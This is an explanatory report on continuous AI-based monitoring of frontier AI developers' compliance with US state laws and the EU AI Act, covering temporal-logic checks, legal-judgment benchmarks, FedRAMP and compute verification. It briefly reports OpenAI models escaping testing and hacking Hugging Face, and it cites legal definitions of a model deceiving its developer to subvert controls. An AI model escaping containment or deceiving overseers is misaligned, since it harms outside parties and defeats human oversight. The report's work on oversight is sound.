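# Using AI to Monitor Frontier AI Developers Continuously for Compliance

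## What continuous AI monitoring of AI developers means

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the demanding duties apply only to developers that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

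The large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. Outsiders check fairly little of this. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe outside evaluations of particular models by groups such as METR and Apollo Research, along with ordinary security certifications. They found little evidence that these evaluations or certifications check whether a company follows its own framework.

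One proposed remedy is an AI monitor, an AI system that examines evidence about a developer and reports possible breaches of the developer's duties. Monitoring is continuous when the checks run on evidence as the developer produces it, rather than on fixed or occasional dates. The checks need not be instant, so a nightly check of the day's records would count, but an annual audit would not.

### From a duty to a decision

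A continuous monitoring system has five parts, in order: a duty, evidence, a check, an alert and a decision. The duty might be a company's promise, in its safety framework, to test every model for dangerous capabilities before internal deployment (when its own staff start using the model for their work).

A developer must do what it has promised, and that duty can be legally binding. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first failure and up to $3 million for each later one. The requirement to test before internal use comes from the company's framework, not the statute. The company could have written a weaker requirement and may still replace this one, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

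The evidence consists of a deployment log and test records. The log lists each model that goes live on the company's internal servers, with an identifier and a time. The test records show which model the testers examined, which tests they used, and when they finished. For each entry in the log, software looks for a test record with the same identifier and an earlier finishing time. If a model went live on Tuesday and its tests ended on Thursday, the monitor raises an alert, which is a report of a possible breach.

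A person then has to decide what happened. The company may have broken its promise, or the testers may have finished on Monday and filed the results under the model's old name. In the second case, the alert is a false positive and someone should fix the naming.

Nothing so far needs AI, since an ordinary database query could match the two lists. AI becomes useful when the records are untidy, such as when the test results are in a forty-page document or a manager granted an exception in a chat thread. It could also help with harder cases, such as when the model in the log is a lightly retrained copy of one that passed its tests a month earlier. Whether the company broke its promise then depends on whether the copy counts as a new model, and timestamps aren't enough to decide that.

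### Why check continuously

Retrained copies are likely to be common inside these companies. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff can retrain an internal system on company code, connect it to new tools or split it into variants whenever they like, because no outside customers need a stable version. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily through February. By March its capabilities may differ substantially, yet the company may have disclosed nothing, because each adjustment was too small to count under criteria the company wrote itself. Public releases are also frequent, with Gomez and colleagues citing a figure of roughly 110 days between major models, so about three would fall between annual audits.

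Internal deployment also falls outside reviews that regulators tie to release. The California and New York laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they require a public transparency report on the model only when that happens. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish one for a model that only employees use, though that model may be riskier than the public version. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use in-house "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can have permissions no customer gets, such as launching training runs. Outsiders have few ways of noticing trouble, since no customers or independent researchers are using the model.

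AI models can also harm outsiders before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This single case is enough to disprove the assumption that risk begins when a product reaches the market.

The argument for continuous monitoring has limits, though. A monitor that compares test records with deployment logs can show that the tests ran on time, but it cannot improve the tests themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Gomez and colleagues add that frequent audits slow down development and safety teams, and that giving auditors technical access creates a security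 risk. Continuous checking therefore looks most worthwhile for plain facts that change often, such as whether the tests ran and who has access to the model, and least worthwhile for judgments such as whether a remaining risk is acceptable.

### Where the idea comes from, and what it would run on

Continuous monitoring has a precedent in accounting. Internal auditing as a discipline dates from the 1930s, and for decades auditors checked samples of paper records after the fact. Once companies kept their accounts on computers, auditors could have software test every transaction as it arrived and look only at the exceptions, a practice called continuous auditing. In 1991, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described an early version at AT&T Bell Laboratories. It drew data from a billing system, calculated measures that auditors had chosen, and raised an alarm when one of them left its expected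 range. Accounting already had settled rules for what a correct record looks like, an advantage that AI auditors lack.

Proposals for monitoring AI developers use three kinds of evidence. Compute reports state how much computing power a developer used, where and for what. Logs are time-stamped records of what people and systems did. Automated audits check a model, a document or a practice against stated criteria, mainly using software. In the example of the untested model, a compute report could reveal a large training run, which would mean there is a model that should appear in the test records. The logs would show when staff began to use it. An automated audit could rerun some of the tests, or compare the written results with the commitments in the framework.

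Compute reports would also address a circular problem that Kwon and Casper identify. A regulator needs facts such as training compute to know whether the law covers a company, but often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law does. New York addresses this problem through registration. Its statute describes a disclosure statement listing names, addresses, owners and contacts, from which the state can learn who the developers are but not which models they run in-house.

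### The duties in December 2026

Two of the four sets of rules already apply. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. A Code of Practice describes how companies that sign it will comply, and its heaviest commitments apply only to models that pose "systemic risk". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit requirements don't apply until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

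| Law | Applies | What large developers report, and to whom | How often | Outside check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services; framework and transparency reports to the public | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days; transparency report with each new model release | None |
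| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | The same kinds of document, with the confidential ones going to an office in the Department of Financial Services; also a disclosure statement | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours; statement every two years | None |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | The same kinds of document, with the confidential ones going to the state's emergency management agency; incidents also to the Attorney General | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours; statement every year | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
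| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | Since August 2, 2025 | Safety framework, model reports and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Model report at market entry and after material changes; incidents when they occur | No independent monitoring; regulators rely on the company's reports |

In all three states the incident deadline shrinks to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

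The summary of risks from internal use is the closest thing in these laws to regular monitoring, but it falls well short. Developers send it without the underlying test data or logs. They can also change how often they send it. The California rule, quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, lets a developer specify another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the state. In New York and Illinois, officials have to agree to the change. The state laws also expect a framework to cover the review of risks before a company uses a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper found no definition of "extensively" in the California or New York statute. In the running example, California would receive a company-written account of internal risks four times a year, but could not tell from it that one model went live two days before its tests ended.

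Incident reports would not reveal it either, because a skipped test is not a critical safety incident. The New York definition covers injuries or deaths after loss of control of a model or after someone tampers with or steals its weights (its trained parameters), harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a model that broke into another company's systems could fall outside all of these if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed under $1 billion and the model deceived no one at its developer. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery of the incident, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's 72-hour deadline can start running earlier, once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.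 An alert from a company's own AI monitor might be enough to start it.

Opinions differ on how much verification SB 53 provides. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) presents the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies can verify their claims. Kwon and Casper see no mechanism in either the California or the New York law for checking that a submitted summary is accurate. They seem closer to right about the current law, because receiving reports is of limited use without access to the records that would expose a false one. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

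Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits of these developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or be paid according to the result. The company must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, which in the example ought to include the deployment log and the test records. However, the audit happens only once a year, and the company can insist that auditors read the material on its premises and take no copies. A smaller clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matters more for monitoring by software. It requires large developers to supply the risk summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Latham & Watkins list no counterpart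 in California or New York.

The EU rules cover internal use less directly. The AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service for its "own use", and a recital treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in operational use inside companies, with a narrow exception for systems that exist solely for scientific research. The Code of Practice also comes closer to continuous assessment than the state laws do, because it ties reassessment to events such as giving a model new tools, though the provider decides whether a change is material. It is also unclear what regulators would receive. If the recital works as Kwon and Casper suggest, providers should have to submit a detailed model report for many internal models, yet they expect regulators to see mainly the high-level framework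 for any model that stays in-house.

The state duties may also be short-lived. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

### What exists and what is only proposed

The duty is the most developed of the five steps. Much of the evidence probably also exists inside the companies. Gomez and colleagues include logs, monitoring systems and code in the material an auditor could use. But outsiders have no way to receive such records as the company creates them. Continuous checking of legal duties by an outside AI monitor is still a proposal. Gomez and colleagues discuss continuous auditing as one option among several, but only for a company's own internal auditors, who report to its board. None of the four sets of rules requires a developer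 to run an AI monitor or to pass on its alerts.

The bodies that would make the decisions are still being set up. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Two months later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Registration for developers had opened by then. California collects incident reports and risk summaries through an online portal, and its first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027.

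No regulator appears to run a continuous AI monitor over a frontier developer. The state offices and their European counterpart receive documents that companies write, and can sometimes ask for more. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where the regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

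## Turning legal duties into checks that software can run

Before software can check a duty, someone has to decide which records count as evidence and what in them would amount to a breach. This takes minutes for some duties, such as California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, where the check is little more than subtracting one date from another. A promise not to deploy a model before testing it is also fairly precise, but the software has to check the order of events that may be months apart in the log. The hardest duties to check are those that call for judgment, such as a requirement that a company's risk management be adequate.

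### Exact duties

A check on the California deadline needs two timestamps: when the company discovered the incident and when the state received the report. The software raises an alert if they are more than 15 days apart, or if 15 days have passed since discovery without a report. The state's portal can supply the time of receipt, but the time of discovery has to come from the company, and people can disagree about when a puzzling log entry became a discovered incident. New York's "reasonable belief" standard is even harder to code.

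Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that the information behind an automated compliance check must be complete, current and verifiable. If a company never logs an incident, the record is incomplete and the deadline check finds nothing wrong.

A regulator can avoid relying on a company's record of when an event happened by creating the event itself. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, does this with test messages. In 2025, its messages about an emergency cybersecurity directive repeatedly failed to reach cloud providers, which FedRAMP (2026) blamed on poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. It now runs a test every quarter. Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), a provider must complete the actions in each message by the deadline given in the message. FedRAMP knows when it sent the message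 and can see whether the provider acted, so it doesn't need the provider's account. A state AI office could test a developer's incident contact the same way, though a prompt reply would show only that someone reads messages sent to that contact.

### Duties about the order of events

Computer scientists have long used linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about order, to verify software and hardware. It takes the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" and adds a few words about time, chiefly *next*, *until*, *always* and *eventually*. "Always stop at red lights" becomes "always: if the light is red, then stop". The promise to test before deployment becomes "not live until tested".

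Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) used this logic in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* to build a family of algorithms called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). They designed it for businesses that build products on AI models rather than for model developers, but the same logic can be applied to a developer's deployment log. TRAC observes a system's inputs and outputs at each step, without needing access to its internals. A labeller, which can be a language model, turns these into simple facts, such as "tests finished" or "model live". TRAC then rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the log must contain for the original rule to hold.

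In the example of the model that went live on Tuesday and finished its tests on Thursday, the rule carries over unchanged on Monday because the model is neither tested nor live. On Tuesday the model goes live with its tests unfinished. Nothing that happens later can make the rule true, so it reduces to "false" and TRAC reports a violation that day, along with the log entries that led to it. Thursday's results cannot cancel the alert. If the tests had finished on Monday, the rule would have reduced to "true" and TRAC would have had nothing left to check for that model. The same procedure works on a live feed or on last year's log.

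TRAC can also return the verdict "not violated or satisfied yet". Alamdari and colleagues use the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. A company that has left an invoice unpaid for ten years has not broken this rule, because it could still pay tomorrow. Similarly, software can never report a breach of a promise to review a model "after deployment" unless the drafter sets a deadline.

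Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from AI agents in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game and doing elementary science experiments. The agents were told to follow rules, such as delivering one package before another, but sometimes broke them. For comparison, language models judged the same logs using the rules in plain English. TRAC detected violations more reliably than these judges in all three settings, even when a small model did its labelling and the largest models did the judging. Giving the judges a correct list of facts for every step did not reliably help, which suggests they had trouble following the sequence of steps and not just reading the log.

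A separate experiment used artificial logs to isolate that weakness. The models had to determine whether event B ever followed event A, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about ten steps and fell to nearly chance as the gap grew. Frontier models handled this simple rule, but their accuracy fell in much the same way when the rule had many branches. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20.

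The main comparison somewhat favoured TRAC, because the researchers defined the right answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. The judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, are also well behind today's models. A current AI agent could write a short program to check the order of events. This would be similar to what Alamdari and colleagues recommend, which is to have a language model read the text and conventional logic keep track of time.

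TRAC's mathematical guarantee holds only if the labels are perfect. The labelling models were right at least 98% of the time in the science setting, as were all but the smallest in the cooking game. In the truck setting, none exceeded 79%. Labelling would probably be the weak point in a developer's records too. A person or a model has to decide whether a half-finished set of tests counts as "tested", and such decisions determine the result before any logic is applied. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call the "Formalism Trap", where a formal rule can miss much of the social concept behind it.

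Another version of TRAC is meant to prevent violations. It samples what an agent might do over the next three steps and intervenes if a breach looks likely, for instance by reminding the agent of the rule or by picking the safest of five candidate outputs. In every combination of model and setting, at least one kind of intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in performance. The equivalent at a frontier developer would be a deployment system that blocks the release of an untested model, which is better than an alert where a company can build it.

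### Duties that call for judgment

No formula defines adequate risk management, so researchers have asked whether language models can reproduce lawyers' judgments. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests this using the EU AI Act. Because real compliance documents are rarely public, the team had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, with uses such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, and the team steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards a violation. Three annotators, from a pool of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

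The annotators disagreed most sharply about whether a credit-scoring system met Article 9, which covers risk management. Three trained people read the same page and came to opposite conclusions, with one giving it a 1 and the other two a 5. Across all the excerpts, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the spread came from two annotators who leaned in opposite directions, and excluding them raises the figure to 0.786.

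Ten language models then scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the median of the three human scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement was 0.863 on a similar scale (weighted Cohen's kappa), and GPT-5 reached 0.849. The weakest model, o3 mini, reached 0.624. It was also lenient, scoring above the human median on 54% of excerpts and below it on fewer than 2%. For a regulator, leniency is worse than random error because a lenient monitor lets breaches through. The researchers tried to correct the same tendency in GPT-4o by asking for harsh and critical answers. This reduced the bias but worsened performance on the other three measures.

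The best of these scores are high, and newer models would presumably do better. But the scores compare a model's answer with the experts' median, which hides disagreement among the experts. In the credit-scoring case the median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would count as exactly right even though one expert in three saw a probable breach.

The fictional documents also made the task easier than real supervision. The model that wrote them had instructions on what to get wrong, so the evidence of a breach was supposed to be in the text. A real company can leave out the damaging fact, which is one reason human assessors may also look at source code and transcripts of staff interviews. The excerpts all describe "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, and don't cover the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones aimed at frontier developers.

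Answering questions about the law is a more basic skill. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, November 2026) tested eight systems on 110 open-ended questions about the EU AI Act. Five were built for regulatory work, and three were general-purpose baselines. GPT-5.4 graded the answers against criteria that an expert had written for each question, and a human reviewer who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with all of them. In a harder round, each question came at the end of a long conversation, and the user then objected that the answer might contain hallucinations.

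| System | Fully correct answers, standard round | Fully correct answers, harder round | Expected references found, standard round | Expected references found, harder round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval from the Act | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 82.3% |
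| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% | 61.6% |
| Undisclosed model with built-in search (baseline) | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 51.3% |

A general model given the text of the Act answered about as well as the best specialist products, whose main advantages were precise citation and shorter answers. The leading systems still missed at least one required point in about one in ten answers. Some of those misses are debatable. For example, the question that systems failed most often was marked correct only for a clear "no", so "not necessarily" failed. Other misses were substantive. The Pharos Labs system told a company to keep logs for six months when, under the marking criteria, the company had no duty to keep them. A monitor that made the same error would raise false alerts.

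The questions covered the Act as it stood on May 1, 2026, so they leave out an amendment that took effect on July 27. Coded rules also go out of date, so someone has to rewrite the check whenever the law changes and keep the old version for conduct that took place under the old law.

### Experience in banking and cloud security

British financial regulators tried to remove the problem of interpretation by publishing rules that software could run. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises more than 50,000 firms, calls this machine-readable and machine-executable regulation in *Digital regulatory reporting*. At an event in 2017, a team turned a small set of reporting instructions into code that pulled the required data from a simulated firm's systems. The FCA and the Bank of England then ran two pilots with large banks in 2018 and 2019. They wanted regulators to publish reporting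 instructions as code and firms to describe their data in a common way, so that software could assemble the reports with little human help.

The official evaluation, the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, used a limited survey to estimate that, under the existing system, a large firm spent about £450,000 a year producing its mortgage reports and another £700,000 changing them, not counting technology. Inconsistent interpretation of the rules was one of the biggest causes of cost. The pilot team spent six weeks on a shared data model for ten mortgage reports and cut the number of definitions from 860 to 160. However, nobody had validated the model or used it with a real firm's live data.

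The team found no existing product that met all its requirements. Some relied on proprietary standards that would have locked firms in to one supplier, and others lacked tools and users. The team also concluded that the scheme probably wouldn't pay for itself if it covered only mortgages, though the business case improved as more types of report were included. It recommended further work, including trials with live data. The regulators commissioned an independent review, which the FCA's *PA Consulting Digital Regulatory Reporting Review Phase 1 and 2* summarises, and planned another on the legal implications of writing instructions as code. The Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2* describes the engagement as concluded once the proof of concept was complete.

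Agreeing on what the data meant seems to have been at least as hard as writing the code. Progress was easier in derivatives, where firms already shared a widely used data standard, than in mortgages. AI developers would start with less agreement than mortgage lenders did, since they have no common definition of a model, a deployment or a completed test. According to the assessment, a regulator who writes the code alongside the legal text can fix an ambiguity before publication, whereas amending a published rule is slow. It is too late to do this for the California and New York statutes, but companies could still do it for their safety frameworks, which they revise themselves.

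FedRAMP got further with a less ambitious design. According to FedRAMP (2025), its certifications were taking more than a year by late 2024, and it had completed only just over 350 in 13 years. Its new route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces hundreds of written descriptions of security controls with a shorter list of Key Security Indicators. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counts 63 of them. Each provider, rather than FedRAMP, builds the automated checks for these indicators, and an independent assessor examines the approach. A check might query every staff account to see whether it requires a second login factor.

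The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and drew 26 complete submissions. FedRAMP reviewed only 13 of them during the pilot because it had not expected so many. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concludes that automated indicators could show a provider's security in nearly real time and replace yearly manual assessments. It also describes submissions ranging from excellent to "terribly confusing". A second pilot applied the method to services that need a higher level of security. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions, certified a small first group in March 2026 and had certified six more providers by late April (FedRAMP, 2026). Reviews went faster when the data had a consistent machine-readable format, when the provider had defined what would count as a failure, and when the assessor had read the code behind the checks. But assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

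FedRAMP 20x is now a permanent programme. Schellman (2026), a firm that carries out FedRAMP assessments, reported that the routes for low- and moderate-impact services opened on August 31. FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full certification at the moderate level on November 2.

This is the best evidence so far that a government can accept automated evidence of compliance, but it comes from FedRAMP's own reviews of volunteers. The largest group in the first pilot was services such as compliance software, whose makers had an obvious stake in the method. FedRAMP's two recaps give the number of submissions and certifications but no figures on security breaches, so it is unclear whether the certified services are any safer.

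FedRAMP's design would suit safety frameworks, because every developer makes somewhat different promises. A developer could write a software check for each promise, and an outside assessor could examine the code and how it defines failure. But FedRAMP has leverage that AI regulators lack. Cloud providers want its certificate so they can sell to federal agencies, while a frontier developer in California or New York needs no certificate to use a new model in-house.

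### Should a law wait until compliance is cheap?

If AI can do much of this work, compliance should become cheaper as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier make this prediction in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, where they expect AI agents to run safety evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators. They therefore propose that a legislature worried about regulating too early could pass a law now that takes effect only when software can handle most of the compliance, a condition they call an automatability trigger. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but the trigger offers something to both sides because it lets a law pass now and caps what the law can cost.

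One example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported, without authorisation, the weights of a model that substantially helps untrained people to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could tell which models the law covered. The system could wrongly include at most 1% of models and wrongly miss at most 1%. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, be available to every affected firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that people could review. All the figures are placeholders.

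O'Keefe and Frazier call their claim "fairly modest" and list several limits. AI agents cannot guard a data centre or shorten a mandatory six-month wait, and some safety testing needs human participants. Measuring how much a tool would save companies also looks difficult. Most seriously, dangerous capabilities might arrive before the compliance tools do, in which case the law would take effect too late.

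The accuracy thresholds would also be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an evaluator would need to test it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and the tool would have to catch every one. It is unclear where 300 such models would come from. Duties that call for judgment pose a more basic problem, because an error rate can be measured only where there is a right answer. In the credit-scoring case from AIReg-Bench, nobody could say whether a tool that answered 5 had made an error. A trigger would therefore work best for exact duties, which are already easy to check, and might indefinitely delay the duties that depend on judgment.

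O'Keefe and Frazier expect a trigger to encourage the development of compliance tools, since it signals a future market for them. But the companies best placed to build an evaluator for frontier models are often the ones the law would bind, and they could postpone the law by not building it.

Cost is also a weaker reason for delay with frontier developers than with small firms. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one high-risk system under the EU AI Act takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. A frontier model would probably cost more to assess, but the most demanding state duties fall only on large companies. Automation would mainly let these companies run checks more often, such as every night, which is impossible with an assessment that takes two days.

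### Cheap compliance and empty compliance

Critics could object that compliance may not mean much if it costs almost nothing. The studies in this section give this objection some support. AIReg-Bench used a small, inexpensive model to write compliance documents for AI systems that did not exist. Legal annotators gave the documents a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5, and 111 of their 360 compliance ratings were the top mark. In the question challenge, answers passed 99.2% of the judgments on professional tone, but the share of answers that were fully correct ranged from about 62% to 90%. Polished paperwork used to be at least weak evidence that someone had done some work, but it no longer is.

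O'Keefe and Frazier suggest rewarding companies that use approved compliance tools, perhaps with fewer inspections or a legal presumption that they complied. They would deny these rewards to any company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information. But to enforce that condition, a regulator would have to discover what the company had left out, and fewer inspections would make this harder.

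Automation need not reduce compliance to paperwork. FedRAMP reports that participants in its second pilot no longer raced to finish documents just before an audit, because the checks ran on their actual systems. The risk is greatest when software checks only what the company has written about itself. In Marino and Lane's design for automated compliance, an "Inspector" looks for breaches and a "Mechanic" repairs them by editing code, data, models or documentation, repeating until the Inspector finds none. If the Inspector checks only documentation, the easiest repair is to rewrite the documentation. If it checks the deployment log, the company can pass only by testing the model before deployment or falsifying the log.

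## Reporting and verifying computing power

A frontier developer writes its own test reports and deployment logs, but others hold some of the records of its computing power. It has to buy or rent chips from companies that keep invoices, and the chips draw metered electricity. If the developer lies about how much compute it used, its figures have to be consistent with those records to go undetected.

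Regulators use training compute to decide which models deserve attention before anyone can test them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for using this measure. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly applies to companies with a lot of money.

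Computing power is still a rough proxy for a model's ability. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and developers now get more of their gains from work done after the main training run. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods of estimation in an annex to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The first starts from the hardware:

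Compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it could theoretically perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

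Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an NVIDIA H100, and utilisation is 40%. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 31 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk. It is about three times California's threshold of 10²⁶. The run would pass the EU threshold on its third day and California's on its 29th. A cluster of this size is no longer unusual, since xAI's site in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024.

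The second method starts from the model:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter for each token. A model with one trillion parameters and 52 trillion training tokens would need about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the run on 100,000 chips. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active parameters.

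The approximation works well for ordinary language models. Erben and colleagues applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6% below a more detailed calculation that accounted for long texts.

The hardware method has more room for error. A chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so a company that uses the wrong peak speed can get an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two. Utilisation also varies during a run. The Commission accepts any method that, in the company's best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A company whose true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, over the EU threshold, could therefore honestly report 8 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

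### What counts as training

Both formulas give the compute for one process, but a company has to decide which processes to add together. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers pretraining (the initial run on a very large body of data), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

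The guidelines allow companies to leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research whose only result is that people learned something. Companies can also leave out recomputation, in which chips repeat calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory.

The exclusion for distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one) may have the largest consequences. A company could spend 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model that only its staff use, then distil it into a smaller product. The product's total would include the computing power used to train it and to generate any private training data, but not the computing power used to train the larger model. Whether the company has separate duties for the larger model would then depend on the EU's rules for internal use, which are unsettled.

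Experts disagree about some of these choices. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude the compute used to generate general-purpose synthetic data, because a company can store the data and use it to train many models. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a recital in the AI Act that lists synthetic data generation as part of training. A monitor that adds up compute needs a settled rule, because otherwise two honest companies could report very different totals for the same work.

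Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a company normally knows this once it has fixed the design and committed the chips, which happens between a few days and two weeks before training begins. But a company that continuously updates the same model has no such moment, and its total computing power keeps growing. A running count would be more useful for these companies than a single notification.

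The thresholds also need updating. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to an update. A threshold that covers that many models no longer identifies the frontier, but raising it would make it easier to hide a training run below it, as the next part explains.

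### Checking a declaration against other records

A regulator can start by asking for both estimates and comparing them. The Commission has been able to demand this information under threat of a fine since August 2, 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The comparison is easy to make, but it is a weak check. Honest estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would call a gap implausible only above a factor of ten. Both estimates also come from the company, which could alter the inputs until the estimates agree. A regulator could make a third estimate from the model's test scores, since more compute usually produces better scores. However, distillation and better training data would make that estimate too high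 or too low.

#### Cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These providers already record who used which chips and for how long, for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a provider could use these records for an audit. The provider would gather each customer's allocation logs and bills, apply the hardware formula to each job, add up the results and check the total against the chip-hours it billed (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour).

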